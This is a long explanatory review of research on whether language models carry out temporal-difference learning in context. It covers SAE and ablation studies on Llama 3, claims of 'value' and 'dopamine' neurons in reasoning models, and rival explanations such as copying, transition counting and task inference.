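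The proof that the estimates converge requires more than (1 + γ)/2 of each state's attention to go to earlier visits to that same state, which is over 95% when γ is 0.9. When Xie and colleagues trained three-layer networks on Boyan's chain, attention became selective in this way. The learned weights also combined the reward, the discounted next value and the current value with the signs plus, plus and minus, as in the TD error. These signs appeared only after attention had become fairly selective.

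*Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that a single linear-attention layer can do the rounds of learning in sequence, without a separate layer for each. The layer does one round, writes the updated w into its output, and reads it back to do the next. A model that reasons in text might therefore spread TD learning over the tokens it generates. *One for All* (2026) constructs a non-linear transformer that runs several rounds of TD learning on any context with one fixed set of weights. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) addresses Q-learning, which also needs the value of the best next action. Its construction uses attention to score each possible next action by its current estimated value.

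These results show that a network with fixed weights can do TD learning, and that training can produce this ability without explicitly targeting it. But they don't establish that language models do it, because the small networks were trained only on value estimation, with prompts that put each state, reward and next state in fixed positions. A language model has to identify the states and rewards from the words in a sentence.

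### Three tasks for Llama 3 70B

Demircan and colleagues looked for TD learning in Llama 3 70B using three tasks, all described to the model in text.

In the two-step task, Llama chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chose left or right again to earn points. The outcomes were fixed. Llama played 100 separate runs of 30 episodes, and the experimenters chose its actions at random in the first seven episodes so it would see more of the options.

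The first choice never earns points directly, so it is a good test of whether a learner looks ahead. Suppose the best option after the apple is worth 9 points. A Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.99 has an error of 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 0 = 8.91 on reaching the apple, so it learns to go there. A myopic learner, which ignores future rewards, has an error of zero and learns nothing about the first choice.

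Llama scored well above chance and often found the best sequence, while the smaller Llama 3 8B stayed near chance. Demircan and colleagues then fitted several learning models to Llama's choices and calculated each model's negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model predicts the choices better. Q-learning scored 2,729 and the myopic model 2,864, a statistically significant difference across runs (p = 0.001). The gap averages 1.35 per run, which makes a run's choices about four times as likely under Q-learning. A model that assumed Llama repeated its past actions scored 5,745, worse than random guessing.

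For the grid world task, Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning agents to cross a 5 × 5 grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The agents lost a point for each step and earned one for reaching the goal. Llama received the record of an agent's moves and rewards and predicted each next move.

Llama's predictions improved as the record grew, but it might have been learning the sequence of moves without using the rewards. Replacing the rewards with random ones, while keeping the moves the same, made its predictions of the moves worse. Removing the rewards also made them worse, though only after the agent's early exploration. Reversing the sign of every reward had a smaller effect, perhaps because the goal still stood out from the other squares.

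A reviewer suggested a simpler explanation, that Llama looks up the most successful episode so far and copies the agent's actions. In the two-step task, this look-up model predicted Llama's choices less well than Q-learning did. In the small grid, where the agents soon settled into one route, its predictions were very similar to Llama's. Demircan and colleagues therefore built a 7 × 7 grid in which each episode began at a random square. The look-up model stayed near chance, but Llama still learned to predict the agent's moves, even from starting squares that the agent had previously only passed through.

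The graph task had no rewards. Llama read a list of 401 everyday words produced by a random walk through 15 connected points, which formed three communities of five linked by a few bottleneck points. Each point had four neighbours, all equally likely to come next, so no predictor could average more than 25% accuracy, and Llama reached 24.3%.

TD learning can apply here if the learner predicts future visits in place of future rewards. The result is the successor representation, a table M of how often the learner expects to visit each state from each other state, with later visits discounted. For a particular target state, the error after each step is

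δ = (1 if the current state is the target, otherwise 0) + γM(next state, target) − M(current state, target)

A simpler learner could count which word follows which. These counts are enough to predict the next word, but they don't capture the larger community structure. A step within a community and a step into a new one are equally likely, so both are about equally surprising given the counts. In the successor representation, a step into a new community changes the expected future visits much more than a step within one does.

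Llama's vectors contained information about the larger structure. When Demircan and colleagues plotted the vectors for the 15 words on a plane, with similar vectors close together, the three communities became clearer from block to block. A linear classifier could also pick out the bottleneck points from about block 20 onward. The researchers had assigned new words to the points in every run and tested the classifier on unseen runs, so it could not rely on particular words.

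### The search for an error signal

Demircan and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each task and each of Llama's 80 blocks. They recorded the residual stream just before the model chose or predicted, for example at the word "pick" in the two-step task. The SAEs had 16,384 latents in the first two tasks and 8,192 in the third, but at most a few dozen per block were active. The researchers then looked for latents whose activations rose and fell with the TD errors of a Q-learner, or of a successor-representation learner in the graph task.

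In the two-step task, they added versions in which the rewards or the transitions changed halfway through, which should cause large errors. They also averaged the Q-learner's error over the last four transitions, arguing that a transformer can draw on several past episodes at once and that this setting fitted both the behaviour and the internal signals well. The best match was a latent in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58. In the example runs they plotted, it jumped along with the TD error when the rewards or transitions changed.

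A correlation of 0.58 means the TD error accounts for about a third of the variation in the latent. Bayer and Glimcher's prediction-error model explained a similar share, 29%, in individual monkey neurons, but their figure was an average over the neurons they recorded, while Llama's comes from the single best latent.

The match was closer in the grid world, where the latents that Demircan and colleagues later ablated had correlations of at least 0.75 with the TD error. In most blocks, the best latent correlated more strongly with the TD errors of the agent shown in Llama's prompt than with the errors of a myopic learner or of a Q-learner trained on the random rewards. Correlations with the myopic errors were also high, so the model tracked immediate rewards as well. Other latents correlated more strongly with the Q-values than with the look-up model's values, especially in the larger grid.

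The graph task gave the clearest contrast between a TD error and another kind of error. For each of the 15 points, the researchers took the best-matching latent and averaged its correlation over 20 runs. The highest average correlation was 0.60 with the TD error and 0.18 with the surprise of a learner that counts transitions. For the learned tables themselves, it was 0.62 with the successor representation and 0.49 with the transition counts. A second method, which compares whole sets of vectors without an SAE, gave the same ranking.

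### Removing the signal

To test whether Llama uses these latents, Demircan and colleagues set a latent to zero or multiplied it by a negative number, then replaced the residual stream in the chosen block with the SAE's resulting reconstruction.

| Task | Change | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step | Best TD latent, in block 34, set to zero before each choice | Fewer points, and choices less like a Q-learner's | Zeroing the latent in block 34 least correlated with the TD error did not make the choices less like a Q-learner's |
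| Two-step | Same latent scaled by −10 | Much weaker correlations with Q-values and TD errors afterwards | None reported |
| Grid world | Four TD latents, in four blocks from block 40 onward, set to zero | Much worse predictions of the agent's moves | Zeroing the least correlated latents in the same blocks changed the predictions very little |
| Grid world | TD latents set to zero or scaled | Weaker correlations with Q-values and TD errors | None reported |
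| Graph | Best TD latent, in block 64, set to zero | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%, and correlations with the successor representation weakened | None reported |

The controls in the first and third rows also swapped in the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, so it cannot easily explain why only the TD latents had a large effect. The weaker correlations with Q-values also fit the theory, because if a model uses the error to update its values, removing the error should make them less accurate.

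Zeroing one latent removed about 30% of Llama's advantage over random guessing, which would be right 6.7% of the time with the graph task's 15 words. It also distorted how block 65, immediately after the change, represented the three communities. Latents that correlated with the TD error soon reappeared in later blocks, but the successor representation remained weaker.

This recovery suggests that Llama carries the information by more than one route or recalculates it from the text. The transformer that Wang and colleagues constructed could do neither. Only its bottom row holds the rewards, so setting that row to zero across the context would leave every later error at zero and stop the learning. If Llama does run TD learning, it must do so with more redundancy than that transformer.

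### The conclusion and newer models

Demircan and colleagues report evidence that language models "implement TD learning to solve RL problems in-context". They find this surprising because the models were trained only to predict the next token. They suggest that TD learning helps with prediction by giving the model a more general picture of its task, as the successor representation does for the graph.

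The paper lists several limitations. Each SAE works only for the task it was trained on, so the study did not find one error signal that serves all three tasks. It also did not identify which parts of the network would compute the error. Q-learning matches Llama's choices and latents only imperfectly. The paper suggests adding a preference for repeated actions to the Q-learning model, since language models tend to repeat themselves.

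Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is now several generations old. Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses on two other models from the same year, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Both did worse than Llama on the two-step task, and the learning models predicted their choices less well. The correlations between latents and TD errors were still similar to Llama's, and the grid and graph results closely matched. The team did not repeat the ablations on these models, so the causal evidence comes only from Llama.

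No one appears to have repeated the full set of tests on a newer model. Xu and colleagues trained probes for TD errors in reasoning models, but they studied errors between paragraphs of the model's own reasoning, not learning from rewards in a prompt. The closest recent study of choices within a prompt, *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026), examined the values of actions instead of TD errors. It tested Qwen 2.5 in two sizes and GPT-OSS-20B, a newer open model from OpenAI.

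The models navigated a 5 × 5 grid, seeing only the squares next to them, and shopped on a simulated website. In the grid, Luo and colleagues defined an action's value by the length of the shortest route remaining after it, given what the model had seen so far. On the website, they estimated a click's value by having the model continue from that point in 40 separate runs. Linear probes could rank the actions by value in both tasks. In the grid, the probes ranked them correctly even where an obstacle required a detour and a simple measure of distance would have favored the wrong action.

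The models often chose a worse action anyway. In the grid, the probe was right and the model's choice wrong in 34% to 58% of the situations tested, depending on the model, while the reverse happened in less than 2%. Changing the model's vectors along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on its choices. Luo and colleagues had more success with directions learned from how the vectors naturally change when an action's value changes. They raised the larger Qwen model's average score on the shopping task from 0.358 to 0.452 by using the probe to decide when to intervene.

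Value-like signals therefore also occur in models other than Llama 3 and in more complex games. But the values in Luo and colleagues' grid depend on a map rather than on past rewards, so a model could compute them by planning, without TD learning. Their results also show that a model can represent a value accurately without acting on it, so Demircan and colleagues' ablations matter more to the case than their correlations do.

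## The case for "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in reasoning models

In the Llama experiments, the model played games with explicit rewards or predicted a sequence of words. Xu and colleagues looked for similar signals in a model's own reasoning. The model reads a maths problem and writes a solution over several paragraphs. The experimenters score the solution 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, but the model never sees the score. The value of an unfinished solution is the chance that the model will reach the right answer from there. No reward comes before the end and the discount factor is almost 1, so the temporal-difference (TD) error for a paragraph is how much that paragraph changed the chance of success.

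Xu and colleagues report that a few coordinates of the residual stream, which they call value neurons, encode the chance of success, and that another small group, the dopamine neurons, encodes changes in that chance. Most of their experiments use 7- or 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 further trained with reinforcement learning.

### Why a policy might contain values

Their reason to expect such signals comes from an idealised learner that maximises reward but also gets some credit for keeping its choices varied. A temperature τ sets how much the variety counts. The best policy for this learner, called soft-optimal, chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's Q-value. It follows that

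log probability of an action = (Q − V) / τ

where V is the value of the current state, including the credit for variety. Suppose two possible next steps have Q-values of 0.9 and 0.5, and τ is 0.2. The policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and V is about 0.925. Since a strong language model approximates a good policy, Xu and colleagues argue, its internal vectors may also contain value information.

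They offer this as motivation, not as a proof, and the formula shows why. If both Q-values fall by 0.4, V also falls by 0.4 and the probabilities stay the same, because the policy depends only on how the options compare. A model could therefore choose well between two steps without any record of whether the problem is easy or nearly hopeless.

Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the token's Q-value is the value of that longer text, and Q − V is the change in value, or TD error. For a soft-optimal model, the formula implies that the TD error would equal τ times the log probability of the chosen token, so a unit that registered unlikely tokens would look exactly like one that registered a drop in value. Xu and colleagues measure the plain chance of success, which leaves out the credit for variety, so their measure doesn't follow this rule exactly.

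They also give two reasons why the information might sit in few coordinates. First, predicting whether an answer is right requires only one number, the probability that it is right. Second, the superposition hypothesis holds that networks give dedicated units to features that are common and important in training. But one number can also be encoded along a direction that mixes thousands of coordinates, so we need experiments to find out whether a few coordinates carry it.

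### Predicting success before the answer

To find value neurons, Xu and colleagues trained a probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units to estimate value from the residual stream at a given layer. They used TD errors to push the probe's estimate at each token toward its estimate at the next token, and its last estimate toward the actual score.

They then tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They measured AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. To see how many coordinates the probe needed, they removed them from its input, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The AUC stayed roughly level even with 99% of the coordinates removed. The 7-billion-parameter model has 3,584 coordinates per token, so the remaining 1% is about 36.

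This shows that a small set of coordinates is enough for the prediction, but not that the others lack the information, because several different sets might each be enough. The selected coordinates are fairly stable, though. Sets picked by probes trained on different datasets overlapped far more than expected by chance, especially among the highest-ranked coordinates. Xu and colleagues found similar sparse sets in Llama, Phi and small Qwen 3.5 models, and in coding and instruction-following tasks as well as maths.

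Predictions made before the answer are only moderately accurate. Across four models and two benchmarks, value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67. A linear probe on all the coordinates reached 0.60, the model's stated confidence 0.52 and the probability of its first token 0.48. The length of the question, which requires no access to the model, reached 0.62, and for Qwen3.5-0.8B it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks. The figures for value neurons also come from whichever pruning level worked best, and the other methods involved no such choice. When measured at the end of the response, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

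A probe at the end of the question can rank questions, but not attempts at the same question. If the model answers a question twice and gets it right once, the vector before the answer is identical both times. The probe must therefore be picking up something like the question's difficulty for this model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined this directly in models that run the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, the hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included question difficulty. They could still separate a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain. Predicting which attempt will succeed is closer to estimating the value of a state, since it depends on how the solution is going.

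Other recent work also finds that the vectors predict success, but the time course varies between models. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the first reasoning step reached an AUC of 0.787, which is 98% of what a probe on the whole solution achieved. In a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, the probe separated good and bad solutions most clearly at the first step. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the gap between the probe's scores for good and bad solutions grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the solution went on. TD errors would be larger in a model like the 7-billion-parameter one, because more of the information about the outcome arrives during the solution. The study concludes that the signal is diagnostic and doesn't cause the outcome.

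*HSRM* (2026) found that in Qwen3's thinking mode, vectors from after the thinking phase predict the final result better than vectors from the whole trace. The paper suggests that during thinking the model may temporarily represent a wrong hypothesis that it later corrects. A value signal should likewise fall when the solution goes wrong and recover after a correction. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) let Qwen3 models ask a teacher model questions and found that the question alone, before any reply, shifted the vectors in a way that predicted the final result. The probe's Brier score, the average squared gap between its predictions and the results, was 0.157 for the smallest model and 0.121 for the largest. Always guessing 50% on right-or-wrong results would score 0.25.

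### Value coordinates before reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues compared two models trained from the same Qwen base model in separate reinforcement learning runs. The two shared more value coordinates than expected by chance. These coordinates may already have been in the base model, which had only learned to predict text, but two similar training runs could also have changed the same coordinates. A direct comparison with the base model would be stronger evidence for which explanation is right.

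Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, report results consistent with an origin in the base model. They trained one sparse autoencoder on a small Qwen 2.5 model before and during reinforcement learning, so that each latent kept the same meaning. The largest change in any latent's average activity was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. The latents that grew mostly marked formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. They also tested a related model on 29 problems that its base version had got wrong and its trained version got right. Given 64 attempts, the base version solved all 29 at least once. Longer training did improve the reasoning somewhat.

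Xu and colleagues tested their ablations in layers 2 to 5, where results like these suggest there would be little change. But if the value coordinates come from the base model, the theoretical motivation for them weakens. A base model learns to imitate text, including wrong solutions, so it is not close to a policy that maximises correct answers. Something in text prediction must then have produced the coordinates.

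### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues next set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model and measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The unaltered model scored 75.2%. For comparison, they zeroed the same share of coordinates chosen in four other ways: at random, with a probe trained to predict the next token, by the size of the weights that write to them, and with Wanda, a standard method for finding weights a network can do without.

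| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 71.6% | 65.8% |

Only the value neurons caused a large loss in every layer. Their overlap with the coordinates from the next-token probe was 0.7%, close to the 0.5% expected by chance, so the coordinates the method finds depend on the probe's target.

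It is less clear that the model failed because it lost its estimate of value. The ablation tests used only maths problems, and a maths solution may run to hundreds of tokens. If the damage added a 1% chance per token of an error that ruins the solution, a 300-token solution would avoid such an error only about 5% of the time. A useful comparison would be a long task that needs no judgement about success, such as copying or translating a long passage.

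In another control, Xu and colleagues trained a second probe only on the final score, without TD errors, and removed the top 1% of its coordinates. Accuracy fell to 66.4% on average, compared with 20.3% for the TD-trained probe. They take the difference as a sign that TD training finds coordinates that matter more for reasoning. But the second probe also learned to predict reward, so predicting reward cannot by itself explain the larger drop. The TD-trained probe may have favoured coordinates that are important for some other reason.

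### From value to its changes

A value neuron's activity should stay high while a solution goes well, whereas a dopamine neuron should respond only when the chance of a correct answer changes. To measure these changes, Xu and colleagues had the model complete the solution several times from the end of each paragraph and took the share of correct answers as the value there. The TD error for a paragraph was this value minus the value at the end of the previous paragraph. If three of ten completions are correct before a paragraph and eight of ten are correct after it, the error is about +0.5.

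These estimates are noisy. With ten completions and a true value of 0.5, one estimate has a standard error of about 0.16, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.22. To focus on meaningful changes, Xu and colleagues trained and tested only on paragraphs with an error larger than 0.3 in either direction. This removes much of the noise, but it also removes every paragraph that went roughly as expected.

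They then trained a second probe, built like the first, to predict the error from the activity of all coordinates in a layer. They rescaled each coordinate to average zero over the response, then averaged it over the paragraph's tokens, by analogy with a firing rate. Pruning the probe's inputs again made little difference over a wide range. They call the remaining coordinates "dopamine neurons".

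The probe's score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts all the paragraphs in the right order of error and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. Because the test left out small errors, a probe could score well just by separating the paragraphs that helped from those that hurt. If the two kinds were equally common, a probe that always separated them correctly but carried no information about the size of the errors would still score about 0.87. Noise in the value estimates would lower that score.

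### Neuron 1517

The main example of a single dopamine neuron is coordinate 1517 in layer 5. Xu and colleagues plotted its activity on a problem that the model solved after the value probe had predicted failure. The activity peaked twice, once when the model found a critical logical step and once when it derived the key result. On a problem that the model failed after the probe had predicted success, the activity dropped at the mistake.

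The same coordinate behaved similarly on Minerva Math problems. In one solution, it spiked around the 200th token, as the model reached an important conclusion, then fell back while the rest of the solution proceeded as expected. In another, the model set the problem up correctly in the first 300 tokens, then made an error in the next 100, and the activity fell. The return to a low level after the spike fits a TD error better than a value signal. These examples come from a handful of chosen plots, so they don't show how often the coordinate behaves this way.

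Xu and colleagues also tested whether the dopamine neurons depend on the value neurons. When they zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, the peaks and troughs of coordinate 1517 moved. Zeroing a random 20% of coordinates left its curve mostly intact.

When Campbell and colleagues silenced the source of the value signal in mice, the dopamine responses changed in the directions the TD equation predicts. The equation makes no such prediction about peaks shifting position in a model's reasoning. Removing just 1% of value neurons ruined the smaller model's maths, so removing 20% probably disturbs many coordinates unrelated to prediction errors.

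### Guided search

If the dopamine probe can distinguish helpful paragraphs from harmful ones, it should be able to steer the model. Xu and colleagues had the model write four candidates for each next paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest, until the model gave an answer. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this solved 77.8% of held-out MATH500 problems, compared with 72.2% for picking candidates at random.

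The best competing method scored 75.0%. It rated each candidate by how much more likely the paragraph was under the trained model than under the base model, using a relation much like the soft-optimal one.

The improvement shows that the signal is useful, but not that it is a prediction error. All four candidates continue the same unfinished solution, so the value before the new paragraph is the same for each. Subtracting that value from all four scores doesn't change which is highest, so selecting by a perfect value signal or by a perfect TD error would give the same paragraph every time.

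### Changes since the February version

Xu and colleagues have changed their method and their claims since they first released the paper in February 2026. In the February version, they used only the problems in which the final result contradicted the value probe's first prediction, and they did not measure the error of each paragraph. They smoothed each coordinate's activity over the response, then scored the coordinate by subtracting its typical lowest point in the unexpected failures from its typical highest point in the unexpected successes. They labeled the 50 highest-scoring coordinates in each layer dopamine neurons, and coordinate 1517 was among them.

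This method could easily select the wrong coordinates. Because each curve averaged zero over the response, almost every curve rose above zero at some point and fell below it at another. A coordinate that drifted slowly up and down for unrelated reasons could score well even if its peaks were far from the surprising step. The newer evidence is better because the probe that replaced this method has to match the error of each paragraph, so activity at the wrong moment counts against it.

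The wording about the brain has become more cautious too. The February version described a reward subsystem analogous to the one in the brain. A later version still described a subsystem but said the names came from an analogy with neuroscience. According to that version, the ablations established that the value neurons were necessary for reasoning, specific to reward and connected to the dopamine neurons.

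Xu and colleagues also note that their method needs a score to learn from, so they have not tried it on open-ended writing. They say they have not tested models with more than 32 billion parameters either. The remaining claim is that a small share of a model's coordinates carries enough information to predict whether the model will succeed, and that a similarly small share carries some information about how each paragraph changed its chances.

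## The view that models track reward without temporal-difference learning

A language model could compute an accurate reward prediction error without using it to update its predictions. Suppose a prompt lists rewards of 4, 6 and 5, then 9. A learner that keeps a running prediction expects 5, computes an error of +4 and, with a learning rate of 1/4, raises its prediction to 6. A transformer can instead attend to all four rewards and average them, which also gives 6. It might still compute the +4 error, because that would help it predict the remarks writers often make about results that beat expectations.

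Both systems would make the same choices, and a probe could find the same error in both. They would behave differently only if an experimenter removed the error, in which case the learner's prediction would stay at 5 while the transformer's would still become 6.

This view, the strongest form of the sceptical position, accepts that models contain reward information, which can arise without any training on rewards. Xu and colleagues compared the value neurons of a Qwen 2.5 base model with those of two models that other researchers had trained from it with reinforcement learning. When they paired the base model with each trained model, 28% and 29% of the coordinates in either model's top 1% were in both, against 0.5% expected by chance. Many of the trained models' top coordinates therefore carried information about success before reinforcement learning began.

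### Four claims

The statement that a model "does TD learning" can mean four things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it says | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model chooses or predicts as a temporal-difference (TD) learner would | Tests in which TD learning and its rivals lead to different choices |
| Readout | A probe or latent can recover a TD error from the model's vectors | A match on new data that is closer than the match with reward, value or surprise |
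| Mechanism | The model computes the error and uses it to update a stored value | A stored value, a step that subtracts it and a step that revises it, plus proof that changing the error changes the later value by the expected amount |
| Role | The error does for the model what researchers think dopamine does for the brain | A teaching signal that works across tasks and changes what the model does after the signal has ended |

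The opening example shows how to test the mechanism claim. If an experimenter adds 2 to the error, the learner's next prediction should rise by 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, but the averaging transformer's prediction should not change. A drop in performance after an ablation is weaker evidence, because many kinds of damage lower performance.

Demircan and colleagues make a claim about mechanism when they conclude that language models "implement" TD learning. Xu and colleagues mostly make a claim about what can be read out from a model's internals, and they state that their analogy with dopamine does not establish a biological correspondence.

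### Attending to successful attempts

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, make the claim about behaviour for reinforcement learning in general. They had a model attempt a task repeatedly, with all its earlier attempts and their numerical rewards in the prompt. On one task, the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems within 50 attempts, compared with 49% when the researchers picked the best of its independent attempts. Performance fell when they set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt.

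In another test, GPT-4.1 mini had to guess the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, given only their titles. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that it recovered. The reward rose to 0.59 over 200 rounds, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44, so the model evidently used the rewards. Song and colleagues call their approach a "duck test", meaning that a process that behaves like reinforcement learning probably is reinforcement learning. But a model could pass this test by attending to its best attempts and writing something similar, without computing a prediction error.

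Song and colleagues also found attention heads in Qwen3-32B that could support this. They gave the model prompts containing five earlier attempts at a writing task and randomly labelled each attempt with a reward of 1 or 10. In 597 of 2,048 heads, attention to an attempt correlated with its label, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of these, 249 attended more to high-reward attempts and 348 more to low-reward ones. Because the labels were random, the heads must have responded to the numbers rather than the quality of the writing. They did not switch the heads off, so it is unclear whether the heads caused the improvement.

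Researchers could easily mistake such a head's output for a prediction error. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to one attempt leaves less for the others. Suppose a head gives a high-reward attempt three times the weight of a low-reward one. A single high-reward attempt among four low ones gets 3/7 of the attention, or 43%. If all five are high, each gets 20%. The response to the same reward shrinks as the other rewards increase, as a prediction error would. However, high rewards listed after an attempt reduce its share just as much as those listed before it. A prediction error computed when a reward appears could not depend on later rewards, because a language model's tokens receive information only from earlier tokens.

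The two mechanisms can also lead to different choices. Imagine three episodes:

- A → B → 1 point
- A → D → 5 points
- C → B → 10 points

A Q-learner learns that the best move from B is worth 10, so it goes from A to B, whereas a model that copies the best episode starting at A goes to D. Llama successfully predicted moves on the 7 × 7 grid from squares that had never been starting points, which counts against this simple copying. But a model that attended to several episodes and joined them together could also have succeeded.

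### Copying what came next

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If "right" came after "apple" before, the head predicts "right" the next time "apple" appears. Its predictions don't depend on rewards, so replacing the rewards with random numbers should not affect them. When Demircan and colleagues did this in the grid world, Llama's predictions became worse, so copying alone cannot explain them.

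Copying is harder to rule out in the graph task, which had no rewards. An attention head that copied any earlier successor of the current word would predict the next word correctly about a quarter of the time, as Llama did. The case for TD learning in that task therefore depends on the model's internal vectors. A TD error should jump there when the walk enters a new community of words, while copying gives no reason to expect a change at that step.

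### Counting transitions

A model could also count how often each action leads to each state, then calculate the values by planning ahead. Neuroscientists test for this with a two-step task that includes rare transitions. Suppose left usually leads to an apple and right to an orange. A player goes left, lands on the orange through a rare transition and wins a large reward. A player who knows the usual transitions should now prefer right. An ordinary TD learner would not raise the value of right, because it did not choose right.

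*Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* reports recordings from two macaques performing a task of this kind. After a rare transition, the value estimates for the two options flipped in the caudate, part of the striatum. Knowledge of transitions therefore shapes some value signals even in a region that receives dopamine.

Llama's two-step task had no rare transitions, so it could not provide this test. The test would also be less decisive for a transformer than for a monkey. In the linear-attention construction, each layer processes every transition in the prompt. One layer would raise the value of the orange, and the next would pass the increase back to both actions, giving more to "right" because it led to the orange more often. With enough layers, the network would reach the same values as a planner that had counted the transitions.

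The difference would then be visible only inside the network. A temporal-difference (TD) network would hold an error for each transition, and these errors would shrink from layer to layer. A counting network would hold transition frequencies, which should stay the same if an experimenter deleted every reward.

Counting could also produce the successor representation that Demircan and colleagues found in the graph task. If T is the table of transition probabilities, the table of discounted future visits is

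M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

A network could add up the first few terms without computing an error. Llama's vectors matched M better than they matched the raw counts. This is evidence against Llama only tallying the counts, but not against it chaining them together.

### Inferring the task

A model that has seen many games in training may use the prompt to work out which one it is playing. Suppose it could be playing either of two equally likely games. In one, left gives 10 points on 80% of trials and right does so on 20%. In the other, the chances are reversed. Before play begins, each side is worth 5 points on average. The model then tries left and gets nothing.

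| | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 5 | 5 |
| TD learner afterwards, with a learning rate of 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Task inference afterwards | 3.2 | 6.8 |

The task-inferring model now assigns an 80% probability to right being the better side, so it raises the value of an option it has never tried. Surprises that are uninformative about the game should not affect this probability. If both games occasionally gave a bonus of 50 points, equally often on either side, a bonus would produce a large TD error but leave the probability unchanged.

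Transformers can in principle run this kind of algorithm too. Wang and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues (2024), who constructed transformer weights for two such algorithms. One is Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible version of the task from the learner's beliefs and acts as if it were true. The other is UCB-VI, which plans from transition counts. Wang and colleagues object that these constructions are very complicated and that nobody has shown that training can find them. The case for TD learning is stronger on this point, because training did produce the TD weights in small networks.

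### A maze solver that does not choose by value

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, provide the clearest example of a trained transformer that learns from rewards without temporal-difference learning. They trained a three-layer transformer on many mazes. For each maze, the model received a record of an agent's exploration and had to output the best move from a given position.

In new 5 × 5 grids, the transformer performed almost at its best after the reward had appeared only once in the record. Q-learning agents did worse, even though they could go over the same record many times. The transformer found a shorter route than the one in the record in more than 60% of tests, while random choices did so in 2%.

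In branching mazes, the transformer also did better than Q-learning from places the agent had visited only after its last reward. Standard Q-learning cannot assign value to these places, because no recorded path leads from them to the reward. Fang and Rajan suggest that the transformer had learned in training how to reverse a move.

In the grid, a probe could read value accurately from the transformer's vectors, but the transformer may not have used value to choose its moves. The probe worked better when Fang and Rajan defined value by straight-line distance to the goal instead of by the moves available. If the goal is three squares across and four up, the straight-line distance is 5 but the route takes 7 moves. Further tests suggested that the transformer worked out its position, calculated the angle to the goal and moved in that direction.

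In the branching mazes, the probe could read value reliably only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too short a range to guide the model through a seven-level maze. The transformer seemed to mark the recorded moves that lay on the path between the entrance and the reward. If its current position was on that path, it followed the marks. Otherwise it went back towards the entrance, which was the right move from most positions.

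The marks spread along the path from layer to layer, much as value spreads backward in the linear-attention construction. But a probe could detect the marks early at both ends of the path and only later in the middle, whereas in TD learning value spreads only from the reward end.

Fang and Rajan also tested whether the transformer planned a route when it chose a move. It probably did not, because it could still choose correctly when they blocked its attention to the places in between. They conclude that its methods fit neither standard value learning nor standard planning. The transformer was much smaller than a language model, and its training rewarded correct moves directly, so Llama may work differently. Still, the result shows that value can be decoded accurately from a model that does not use it to choose.

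### Similarity and mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticise the common inference that a network works as the brain does because its activity correlates with brain activity. A network that works as the brain does should show this correlation, but other mechanisms could produce it too, so the inference commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Their example is a clockwork clock and a digital clock with identical faces. Both tell the time, but opening one reveals nothing about the gears or chips in the other.

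They also point out that researchers seldom apply the argument in reverse. When an image classifier mistakes a slightly altered panda for a gibbon, most say that it needs better training, and few conclude that it works nothing like human vision. If a match with the TD error is evidence for a shared mechanism, a failed test of timing or sign should be evidence against it.

Guest and Martin's criticism applies to deductive reasoning, and a correlation can still be good inductive evidence. Its strength depends on how often the same correlation would appear without the mechanism. Suppose that TD learning is initially as likely as all its rivals combined, and that a TD learner would show a certain signal 95% of the time. If the rivals would show it 80% of the time, finding the signal raises the probability of TD learning only from 50% to 54%. If they would show it 10% of the time, the probability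 rises to 90%. Experiments are therefore most useful when the rival mechanisms would produce a different result.

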